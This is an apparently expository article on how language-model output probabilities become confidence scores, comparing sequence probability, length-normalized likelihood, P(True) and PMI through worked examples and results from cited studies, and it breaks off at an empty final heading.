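# Disagreement among logit-based confidence measures in language models

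## How output probabilities become confidence scores

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Researchers use these probabilities to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be correct. A rule that turns output probabilities into one confidence score for an answer or a question is called a readout. One readout takes the probability of the answer's own words. Another asks the model whether the answer is true and takes the probability of the reply "true". Different readouts often rank the same answers differently, which matters to anyone who has to choose between answers. The disagreement also bears on the philosophical question of whether a language model has degrees of belief that such scores could measure.

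A question about a bus shows how much the scores can differ. In *Inside-Out*, a study of factual knowledge that models fail to express, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The researchers collected the distinct answers from 1,000 samples of the model's output as candidates, then added the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which was not among the samples.

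The table gives three scores for each candidate. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the word-sized or smaller pieces of text that a model processes. Length-normalized likelihood is the geometric mean of the same probabilities. P(True) is the probability that the model marks the proposed answer as correct when shown it with the question.

| Candidate | Correct? | Sequence probability | Length-normalized likelihood | P(True) |
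|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 |

Under the first two readouts, BMW leads by a wide margin and Volvo Buses comes last. Under P(True), Volvo Buses ties with BMW Group for first. All three columns come from the same weights, yet Gemma's measured confidence in "Volvo Buses" is almost zero or 98%, depending on the readout. Which of these figures, if any, is the model's degree of belief?

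### From logits to the probability of a text

Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of them, the last layer of the network produces one real number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit; the higher the logit, the likelier that token is to come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

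pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A token's probability is its share of a total, so it depends on which other tokens are included in the sum. In the Volvo case, the softmax for the first token of "BMW" covered Gemma's entire vocabulary, whereas Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) with a softmax over just two tokens, the letters that stood for "correct" and "incorrect".

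To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example "Who directed Fight Club?", to which the model might first add "David" and then, with "David" now part of its input, "Fincher". The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole answer y, with tokens y₁ to y_T, after a text x:

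p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If a model gives "David" a probability of 0.8 after the question, and "Fincher" a probability of 0.9 after the question and "David", the sequence probability of "David Fincher" is 0.72. This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Keeling and Street calculate that fifty words at 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014, which is why software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The geometric mean of those fifty probabilities is still 0.8, so the two standard measures differ by a factor of more than 50,000 on the same text.

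A researcher can score an answer that the model did not generate. They feed in the question followed by the answer, read the probability the model assigns to each answer token given the text before it, and multiply these probabilities. The score for "Volvo Buses" was computed this way. The text before the answer, including any instructions, is called the scoring context. Each probability in the product depends on this context, so changing it can change the score even when the answer stays the same.

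A base model has been trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model, such as the version of Gemma in the table, has been trained further to follow requests and give the kind of reply people prefer.

### Strings and propositions

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who believes more strongly that Vienna is the capital of Austria than that it has more inhabitants than Budapest. A credence applies to the proposition a sentence expresses, rather than to the sentence itself. On the standard view, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so two sentences true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in that proposition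 has the same credence whichever sentence expresses it.

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, so two answers that mean nearly the same thing can have very different probabilities. Asked who made a vehicle, Gemma would answer exactly "BMW" about 76 times in 100 and exactly "BMW Group" about once in 1,000, if sampled at temperature 1 (with the softmax probabilities unchanged). No single degree of belief can equal both numbers. *Are language models rational?* (2024) names this as the main obstacle to assigning credences, or degrees of belief, to a model, because the model's probabilities are for the next token and a further step has to connect them to propositions.

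P(True) looks like such a step, since the model's reply is now about whether an answer is correct, but the table gives some reason for caution. P(True) is 0.941 for BMW and 0.926 for Volvo, although Gekhman and colleagues chose questions of this type because they have a single answer. If two propositions exclude each other, credences that obey the laws of probability cannot both exceed one half. Researchers still routinely attribute credences to models, as Keeling and Street document, often based on an output probability for "True".

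### Calibration and ranking

We can test how well any score predicts correctness, whatever the score measures. There are two standard tests, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct, so 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a score of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

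The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups the answers into bins by score and averages the gaps between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its size. For example, if 60 of 100 answers are in a bin with an average score of 0.9 and 42 of them (70%) are right, and the other 40 are in a bin with an average score of 0.4 and 14 of them (35%) are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), the Anthropic study that introduced P(True), used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while other studies divide the scale into equal intervals.

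The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Of the six Volvo candidates, two are correct and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Under sequence probability, the correct answer scores higher in three pairs, for an AUROC of 0.375. Under length-normalized likelihood, it scores higher in two, for 0.25. Under P(True), it scores higher in five and ties in one, for 0.69. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and eight pairs from one question are too few to estimate how the readouts perform in general.

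AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged but may change the ECE a great deal. Some studies therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), which is sensitive to both poor ranking and poor calibration. A model that always scores 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.21. A model that scored every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 would have a Brier score of 0.

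Two confidence measures can disagree in level or in order. They disagree in level if, for example, one gives an answer 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4. If they still rank all answers the same way, some increasing function converts one scale into the other, so a suitable adjustment fitted to answers of known correctness could make the scores agree. If they rank at least one pair of answers in opposite orders, no increasing function can convert one scale into the other.

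The first two score columns of the Volvo table show both sorts of disagreement. For "BMW" and "Volvo", the length-normalized score is the square root of the sequence probability, within rounding, as expected for two-token answers (presumably the name and a token that ends the reply). BMW's score rises from 0.761 to 0.873 and Volvo's from 0.012 to 0.110, so BMW stays ahead. "BMW Group" has one more token, so its score is a cube root, which raises a small probability more than a square root does. This moves it from behind Volvo to just ahead, 0.114 against 0.110.

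Disagreements in level and in order both matter for the question of credence. A person cannot believe one thing to degree 0.9 and to degree 0.4 at once. But a disagreement in level might come only from a poor choice of scale, which cannot explain a disagreement in order. If Volvo Buses is the most likely answer by one readout and the least likely by another, at most one of the two orderings reflects how strongly the model believes each answer.

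### One question or many

Confidence scores can rank candidate answers to a single question, as in the Volvo table, which a program needs in order to sample many answers and keep the best one. They can also rank a model's answers across different questions, which a program needs in order to decide when to answer and when to pass the question to a person. A score that ranks answers well across questions does not necessarily rank candidate answers to the same question well.

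A confidence score can have a high AUROC by reflecting how hard each question is, even if it doesn't separate correct from wrong responses to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* with two imaginary questions and ten responses to each. For the easy question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. For the hard question, one response is correct and all ten score 0. Pooling the responses gives ten correct and ten wrong ones, which form 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong response. The correct response has the higher score in 81 pairs and the same score in 18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.9. Within each question, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

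A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical score that assigns 0.95 to every answer to questions a model gets right 95% of the time, and 0.05 to every answer to questions it gets right 5% of the time. This score is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for every answer to a given question.

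They also found the pattern in real models. Across nine instruction-tuned models and four reasoning benchmarks, they sampled 30 responses to each question and measured how often a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one to the same question. The best-calibrated method had the model write 0 or 1 as its confidence. After rescaling with one fitted parameter, its ECE was 0.005, but it ranked only 52.2% of pairs correctly. P(True) had an ECE of 0.030 and ranked 62.3% correctly. Length-normalized likelihood had the worst ECE of the methods compared, 0.090, but still ranked 59.0% correctly.

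Zhou and colleagues compared the two tasks directly, testing five newer models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They used four measures of how strongly the model favours its top tokens, averaged over each response. For every model, each measure was better at telling questions apart than at telling correct from incorrect responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance on the second task. The responses contained long passages of reasoning, so the gap may be a different size for an answer as short as "BMW".

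For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the gap follows from the definition. The score estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, and it is computed without a proposed answer. Every candidate answer to the Volvo question would therefore have the same P(IK), so the AUROC of P(IK) within that question would be exactly 0.5, however well it separated the questions Gemma can answer from those it cannot.

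## Sequence probability and length-normalized likelihood

Sequence probability and length-normalized likelihood both come from the probabilities p₁ to p_T of an answer's T tokens. For an answer y to a question x, the formulas are:

sequence probability: P(y | x) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

length-normalized likelihood: P(y | x)^(1/T) = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T]

Many papers report the logarithm of the sequence probability (the summed log-likelihood) or of the length-normalized likelihood (the averaged log-likelihood). Taking the logarithm doesn't change how either measure ranks answers. Perplexity, another common measure, is one divided by the length-normalized likelihood, so low perplexity means high confidence.

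Sequence probability is the probability that the model, sampled at temperature 1, writes exactly the given string. Each sample produces only one complete reply, so the sequence probabilities of all possible replies add up to at most 1. The six probabilities in the Volvo table add up to 0.774, which leaves about 0.23 for all the other replies Gemma might have written.

Length-normalized likelihood is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which is the probability each token would need if all were equally probable and their product stayed the same. It is not the probability of any event, and its values across possible answers do not sum to one. The six values in the Volvo table already add up to 1.175. Suppose a model always writes three tokens, choosing each uniformly from a vocabulary of ten. Each of the 1,000 possible strings has a sequence probability of 0.001 and a length-normalized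 likelihood of 0.1, so the sequence probabilities sum to 1 and the length-normalized likelihoods sum to 100.

### When the two measures disagree

Take two answers, A with m tokens and B with n tokens, and suppose A has the higher sequence probability. Let a and b be the negative logarithms of the two sequence probabilities. Both are positive, and a is smaller than b. After normalization B is ahead if b/n is smaller than a/m, which is the same as

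n/m > b/a

The right-hand side is greater than 1, so n must be greater than m. Normalization can therefore reverse the ranking of two answers only in favour of the one with more tokens, and two answers with the same number of tokens always keep their order.

For example, suppose sequence A has two tokens whose probabilities multiply to 0.20, and sequence B has four tokens whose probabilities multiply to 0.12. B's negative logarithm is 1.32 times A's (2.12 versus 1.61), but B has twice as many tokens, so its normalized score is higher, at 0.589 versus 0.447. B would rank above A after normalization with any product above 0.20², or 0.04. In the Volvo table, the three-token "BMW Group" moved above the two-token "Volvo" for the same reason.

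An extra token can never raise an answer's sequence probability, but it raises the normalized score whenever its probability is above the current score. The first piece of an unusual name, for example, may be improbable, while the remaining pieces are almost certain because the first piece largely determines the spelling. A name whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.05, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 has a sequence probability of 0.049 and a normalized score of 0.469. The model would give this name in about one reply in twenty and answer A in one in five, yet the name has the higher normalized score.

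### Tokenization, characters and the end of the reply

The number of tokens in an answer depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Common words are often a single token, while rare words are often split into several. Suppose two models give an answer the same sequence probability, 0.20, but one tokenizer splits it into two tokens and the other into four. The normalized scores are then 0.447 and 0.669. Two models' normalized scores may therefore differ only because their tokenizers do.

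Some evaluations avoid this by dividing the summed logarithm by the number of characters. If answer A above has 12 characters and B has 10, the scores per character are 0.875 and 0.809, so A again scores higher. The same rule for reversals applies, with characters in place of tokens. Other evaluations divide by bytes. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, most accented letters take two and most Chinese characters take three, so the choice between characters and bytes matters when answers mix scripts. The choice of unit changes which answers count as long, but the score still depends on length whichever unit is used.

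A researcher also has to decide whether to include the end-of-text token, which marks the end of the model's reply. Without this token, the product is the probability that the reply *begins* with the given string. The score of "BMW" would then include every reply that continues with "BMW Group" or "BMW engines", and no answer could score higher than its own opening words. Including the token gives the probability of that exact reply. In the earlier example, "David Fincher" had a sequence probability of 0.72. If the model often goes on to say something about the film, and the end-of-text token therefore has a probability of only 0.5 after the name, including it lowers the sequence probability to 0.36.

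The marker affects the normalized score most when the answer is short. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.30 and the marker after it has a probability of 0.98, counting the marker raises the normalized score from 0.30 to 0.54. Counting it would hardly change the score of a fifty-token answer.

### The case for dividing by length and the case against

The usual argument for normalizing is that sequence probability penalizes longer answers. Two correct programs can differ in sequence probability by many orders of magnitude because one is a hundred tokens longer. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) normalize for this reason in *Functional Entropy*, a study of confidence scores for generated code.

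The argument for dividing by length is convincing when the extra tokens add no claim. "Fincher" and "The film was directed by David Fincher" give the same answer, and the second is less probable only because of its wording. But "David Fincher, in 1999" adds a date that could be wrong, so it should have a lower probability than "David Fincher", and dividing by length adjusts for both kinds of extra token in the same way.

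Averaging can also hide one low-probability token among many high-probability ones. Bouchard and colleagues tested this on 1,055 Python problems, where one wrong token can break a program. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length-normalized score had an AUROC of 0.580, compared with 0.762 for the probability of the least likely token. This minimum also did better for the two other Gemini models, but slightly worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

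The length penalty does not always spoil the ranking. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) warn that raw sequence likelihoods are not comparable across inputs, partly because of length. They mapped the scores onto a scale from 0 to 1, but this keeps the order of the answers (apart from ties among the most extreme values), so any length effect remains. With Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B model, the AUROC was still about 0.84 on each of the reading comprehension, trivia and school mathematics question sets. It was lowest, 0.673, on yes/no questions, whose answers are all one token long.

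A more theoretical case against normalizing comes from Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. They start from proper scoring rules, which compare a probability forecast with what actually happens. Under such a rule, a forecaster cannot do better on average than by stating the true probabilities. One of them, the zero-one score, gives a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the one the forecast rated most likely, and 1 otherwise. Now let the forecast be the model's distribution over strings, let the outcome be a string sampled from that model, and let y* be the most likely string. The outcome is y* with probability P(y* | x), so the expected penalty is

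1 − P(y* | x)

The plain sequence probability of the most likely string, y*, thus determines the model's uncertainty, and the derivation does not involve length. Searching all possible strings for y* is infeasible, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. They call the negative logarithm of the resulting string's probability G-NLL and describe the length-normalized version as a heuristic.

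G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721 across six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three question sets. The best of five established measures, each computed from ten sampled answers, averaged 0.707. But the same results give some support to length normalization. Two of the five measures were entropies, which measure how widely the model's probability is spread over different answers, and both also came in length-normalized versions. Normalizing raised the average AUROC of one from 0.677 to 0.689 and of the other from 0.690 to 0.703.

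The derivation is also limited to uncertainty about which string the model will write, so a model that always gives the right answer, but in four equally likely wordings, still has an expected penalty of at least 0.75. The derivation covers only the most likely string, so it yields one number per question and doesn't justify ranking "Volvo" against "Volvo Buses" by their sequence probabilities.

### Length bias that survives normalization

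Whether a score has a length bias depends on how length relates to quality in the task. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how both uncertainty scores and output quality vary with length. They used eight translation datasets, one of news summaries and one of school mathematics, with up to 2,000 outputs per dataset from three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line to the uncertainty score as a function of output length.

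On translation, the negative log of sequence probability rose with length in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, with slopes from 0.20 to 0.63, so longer translations looked less certain. Dividing by length overcorrected this bias and made longer translations look more certain. The per-token average fell with length in all 24 combinations, with slopes from −0.004 to −0.175, all but two of them statistically significant.

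Vashurin and colleagues treat translation quality as practically independent of length, but their figures only partly support this. The slopes for three automatic quality measures ranged from about −0.18 to 0.17, much smaller than the slopes for sequence probability but similar in size to those for the per-token average. The bias of sequence probability is therefore well established on these datasets, but some of the trend in the per-token average could reflect real differences in quality.

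The mathematics problems give clearer evidence against the per-token average. Longer solutions were wrong more often (the slope of accuracy against length was −0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.19 for Gemma 2 9B). The per-token average nevertheless indicated more confidence in longer solutions, whereas sequence probability correctly indicated less.

To correct for this, Vashurin and colleagues subtract the fitted line from the score, which leaves a measure of how uncertain an output looks compared with others of the same length. Where quality itself depends on length, they estimate that trend from labelled examples and add it back. They judge the result by how much average quality improves as a program discards the least certain outputs, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is a perfect ranking. For Gemma on the mathematics problems, sequence probability stayed at 0.30,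 while the per-token average rose from 0.25 to 0.36. For Llama, sequence probability rose from 0.32 to 0.33 and the per-token average from 0.30 to 0.38. The correction moved the per-token average from below sequence probability to above it for both models, so its length bias had been obscuring useful information.

### Length bias in the correctness labels

To compute an AUROC, researchers must label every answer correct or wrong, and these labels can have a length bias too. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, then combines the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. If the reference is "David Fincher" and the model answers "Fight Club was directed by David Fincher", the overlap covers two of the answer's seven words and both words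 of the reference, for a combined score of 0.44. Several studies set the threshold for a correct answer at 0.5, so they would label this correct answer wrong.

Long answers also have low sequence probabilities, so the same answers get both low confidence and a "wrong" label. This raises the AUROC of sequence probability for a reason unrelated to the model's knowledge. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed this in practice in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They applied eight confidence methods to sentence-length answers from four models on four question sets, and varied only the labelling method, comparing seven. The ranking of the confidence methods changed with the labels, and sequence probability and perplexity were among those that moved most. As a check, they included answer length alone as a confidence method. It was competitive when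 labels were based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when another language model judged correctness.

Santilli and colleagues also had four people rate each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed most closely with the raters, which suggests that the judges' rankings of the confidence methods are the most trustworthy.

Random labelling errors would do less damage. If half the answers are correct and a random 10% of the labels are wrong, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 fall to 0.74 and 0.66, but their order stays the same. Errors that depend on length raise some AUROCs and lower others. Such errors could affect the evidence for G-NLL, whose AUROC on short answers was between 0.79 and 0.84 when Aichberger and colleagues labelled by word overlap, and between 0.70 and 0.73 when a language model judged the same answers.

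In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing favorable labels. They counted how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three across their question-answering tests, first using the average of several language-model judges and then using the labels that favored that method most.

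| Method | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| G-NLL | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Even with the averaged judges, answer length ranked in the top three more often than perplexity did. Length is therefore informative about correctness on some of these datasets, and dividing by it may discard that information. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that normalization was harmful in practically every setting except detecting inputs whose words had been shuffled. All three inventors of G-NLL are among the paper's four authors, so this is not independent support for the measure.

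### Summed against averaged likelihood in multiple-choice questions

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the two measures on multiple-choice questions, mainly as baselines for a test of whether models can check their own answers. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The prompt listed the options, and Phalod scored the full text of each one by its summed and averaged log-likelihood. A softmax over the options turned each set of scores into shares that add up to 1. For each measure, the option with the largest share was the chosen answer, and that share was the confidence.

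| Questions | Model | AUROC, averaged | AUROC, summed | ECE, averaged | ECE, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.119 | 0.216 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.166 | 0.155 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.080 | 0.336 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.383 | 0.576 |
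| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.109 | 0.237 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.075 | 0.351 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.123 | 0.252 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.040 | 0.392 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.399 | 0.556 |

The summed score had the higher AUROC in eight of the ten cases and the worse calibration error in eight. It probably ranks better because the options are in the prompt, though Phalod did not test this. Once a model has begun to copy an option, the remaining tokens are nearly certain, so its preference shows mainly in the first token or two. For example, if a two-token option starts with a probability of 0.3, a twelve-token option starts with 0.1, and all later tokens have a probability of 1, the summed score gives the options shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging turns 0.3 into 0.55 and 0.1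 into 0.83, so the longer option wins with a share of 0.60.

The example also suggests why the averaged score is often better calibrated. Averaging pulls the shares closer together, which keeps confidence low, and low confidence suits most of these models because they were often wrong. TinyLlama, the smallest, got only 28% of the ARC questions right under the averaged rule. Its ECE was 0.080, so its average confidence must have been within eight percentage points of that accuracy. But its AUROC was 0.484, slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

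The two rules sometimes choose different options, and Phalod graded each rule on its own choices, so the AUROC columns do not compare ranking alone. A rule can rank its answers better and still make more mistakes. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B had a slightly higher AUROC with the summed score, but among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence under each rule, 59% of the summed rule's answers were wrong, against 53% for the averaged rule. For the larger Qwen-7B, the summed rule had both a higher AUROC and a lower error rate, with 38% wrong against 44%.

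## Competition between different wordings of the same answer

A correct answer can have a low sequence probability because of its length, but also because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates this with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" and the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model that writes its own answer is much more likely to write "Bathtub". The probability given to "Bathtub" leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", which can then be less probable than "Puddle".

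Suppose a model gives "Bathtub" a probability of 0.60, "A bathtub" 0.20, "Puddle" 0.03 and "Whirlpool bath" 0.01. It would name some kind of bath in 81% of its replies. But if the listed options include "Puddle" and "Whirlpool bath" and neither of the other two, a program that picks the option with the highest sequence probability would pick "Puddle".

A surface form is one particular wording of an answer. Surface-form competition occurs when a model divides probability among different wordings of the same answer, which lowers the score of each. This does little harm when the model writes its own answer, because any correct wording is acceptable, but it matters when a researcher scores one fixed wording. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of naming the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if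 "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability. "U.S. of A." scores poorly because people rarely write it, so dividing by length does not reliably fix the problem.

### How much difference competition can make

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned surface-form competition into a quantity. For each option ℓ, let G(ℓ) be its answer class, the set of all wordings that give the same answer. The amount of competition is the probability that the classes have beyond the listed wordings:

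competition = Σ [P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x)], summed over the options

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so researchers can rarely compute this sum. They can bound it, however. If the listed options have a total probability of M, the other wordings can have at most 1 − M between them. (This assumes that no option is the opening of another, or that the scores include the end-of-text token.) Competition therefore cannot change which option wins if

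1 − M < P(first option) − P(second option)

Wiegreffe and colleagues give "Whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35. That leaves 0.10 for replies outside the options, which is less than the gap of 0.20 between the two. Even if all those replies were wordings of "Puddle", its total would be only 0.45. Now suppose the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.35, so that the outside probability is 0.20 and the gap is 0.10. If 0.16 of the outside probability belongs to wordings of "Puddle" and 0.04 to wordings of "Whirlpool bath", the totals are 0.51 and 0.49, and the choice changes to "Puddle". The choice stays the same if most of the outside probability belongs to wordings of "Whirlpool bath" or to neither answer.

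It is possible to know which answer wins without knowing its exact confidence score. In the first case, "Whirlpool bath" wins whatever the other replies are, but the probability of its answer class could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65.

The same test applies to the Volvo table, where BMW had a sequence probability of 0.761, Volvo had 0.012, and the replies outside the table had about 0.226 in total. Even if all of those replies were other wordings of "Volvo", all the wordings together would have only 0.24, well below BMW's 0.761. Surface-form competition therefore cannot explain why BMW leads under sequence probability while "Volvo Buses" ties for first under P(True).

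Accuracy does not always rise as more probability falls on the listed options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this relationship with six models and three question sets, using prompts with and without the list of options and with up to eight worked examples. For FLAN-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, the rank correlation between the options' total probability and accuracy was 1.00 on every set. For OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, it was −0.84, −0.91 and −0.42. Base models may do best with a bare question because it most resembles ordinary text, so the correlations partly reflect how well each model performs with a prompt format.

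In another comparison, listing the answer options mainly shifted probability onto the permitted wordings, while adding the question mainly shifted it among them. On exam questions from 57 subjects, listing the options without the question raised their total probability by an average of 67 percentage points and accuracy by 6. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 points but accuracy by 12.

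### Dividing by the answer's probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no list of wordings. They compare an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral text. Their example comes from COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, and asks whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". The calculation has four steps:

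1. Find the probability of "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because".
2. Find the probability of the same words after "because" alone. This context calls for a cause but leaves out the bar.
3. Divide the first probability by the second.
4. Do the same for "it was crowded" and choose the option with the higher ratio.

In symbols, with x for the question and d for the neutral text, the score of an answer y is

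P(y | x) / P(y | d)

The logarithm of this ratio is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). The "domain" is the kind of text that d leads the model to expect. For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, d was "? the answer is:". The researchers did not use an empty context because the resulting estimates varied wildly.

A little algebra shows why the division can remove competition. The probability of a wording is the probability of its answer class, c, multiplied by the wording's share of that class. If the share is s after the question and also s after the neutral text, then

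P(y | x) / P(y | d) = [s × P(c | x)] / [s × P(c | d)] = P(c | x) / P(c | d)

The share cancels, so a rare wording is no longer at a disadvantage. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.01 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral text, and "Puddle" has 0.03 and 0.0003. The ratios are 1,000 and 100, so "Whirlpool bath" ranks higher. The share cancels fully only if it is the same in both contexts, which may not be true if the question favours one wording.

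The table gives the percentage of questions that the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) answered correctly under each rule. The last column gives the accuracy from choosing the option with the highest probability after the neutral text, without the question. The model is long out of date, but the comparison keeps its weights fixed and changes only the rule for choosing an answer.

| Question set | Sequence probability | Length-normalized | PMI | Neutral text only |
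|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 10.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 16.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 43.5 |

Each of the three rules does best on at least one dataset. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, PMI is almost 25 points ahead of sequence probability. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a passage, PMI is almost 24 points behind the length-normalized score.

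The last column suggests why. On OpenBookQA, guessing scores 25%, while picking the option that is most probable after the neutral text scores 10.6%. The options that are likeliest in general therefore tend to be wrong, and dividing by that probability helps. On HellaSwag, also with four options, the same method scores 43.5%, so PMI loses useful information when it divides by this probability. Holtzman and colleagues explain that many of the wrong continuations, which an older model wrote, fit the topic but are strange on their own. On ARC-Easy they found many stock phrases among the answers, which also favours options that are likely in general.

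They then removed competition by reversing the COPA questions. Instead of scoring two causes after "The bar closed because", they scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored words are the same for both options, so no wordings compete. Their length and their probability after the neutral text are also the same, so the three rules must choose the same option. All three were 83.6% accurate with the largest model, compared with 85.2% for sequence probability, 82.8% for the length-normalized score and 89.2% for PMI on the original questions.

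Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the other two rules score lower than PMI. The accuracy figures only weakly support this. If competition had been lowering sequence probability's score, removing it should have raised the score, but the score fell by 1.6 points with the largest model. Across eight models, the change ranged from −1.6 to +4.0 points. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden a gain.

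In one pair of answers to the original question, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and a variant with 3:30 had one of about −20, a 55-fold difference in probability if the logarithms are natural. In the reversed version, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 given either cause.

### What the ratio measures

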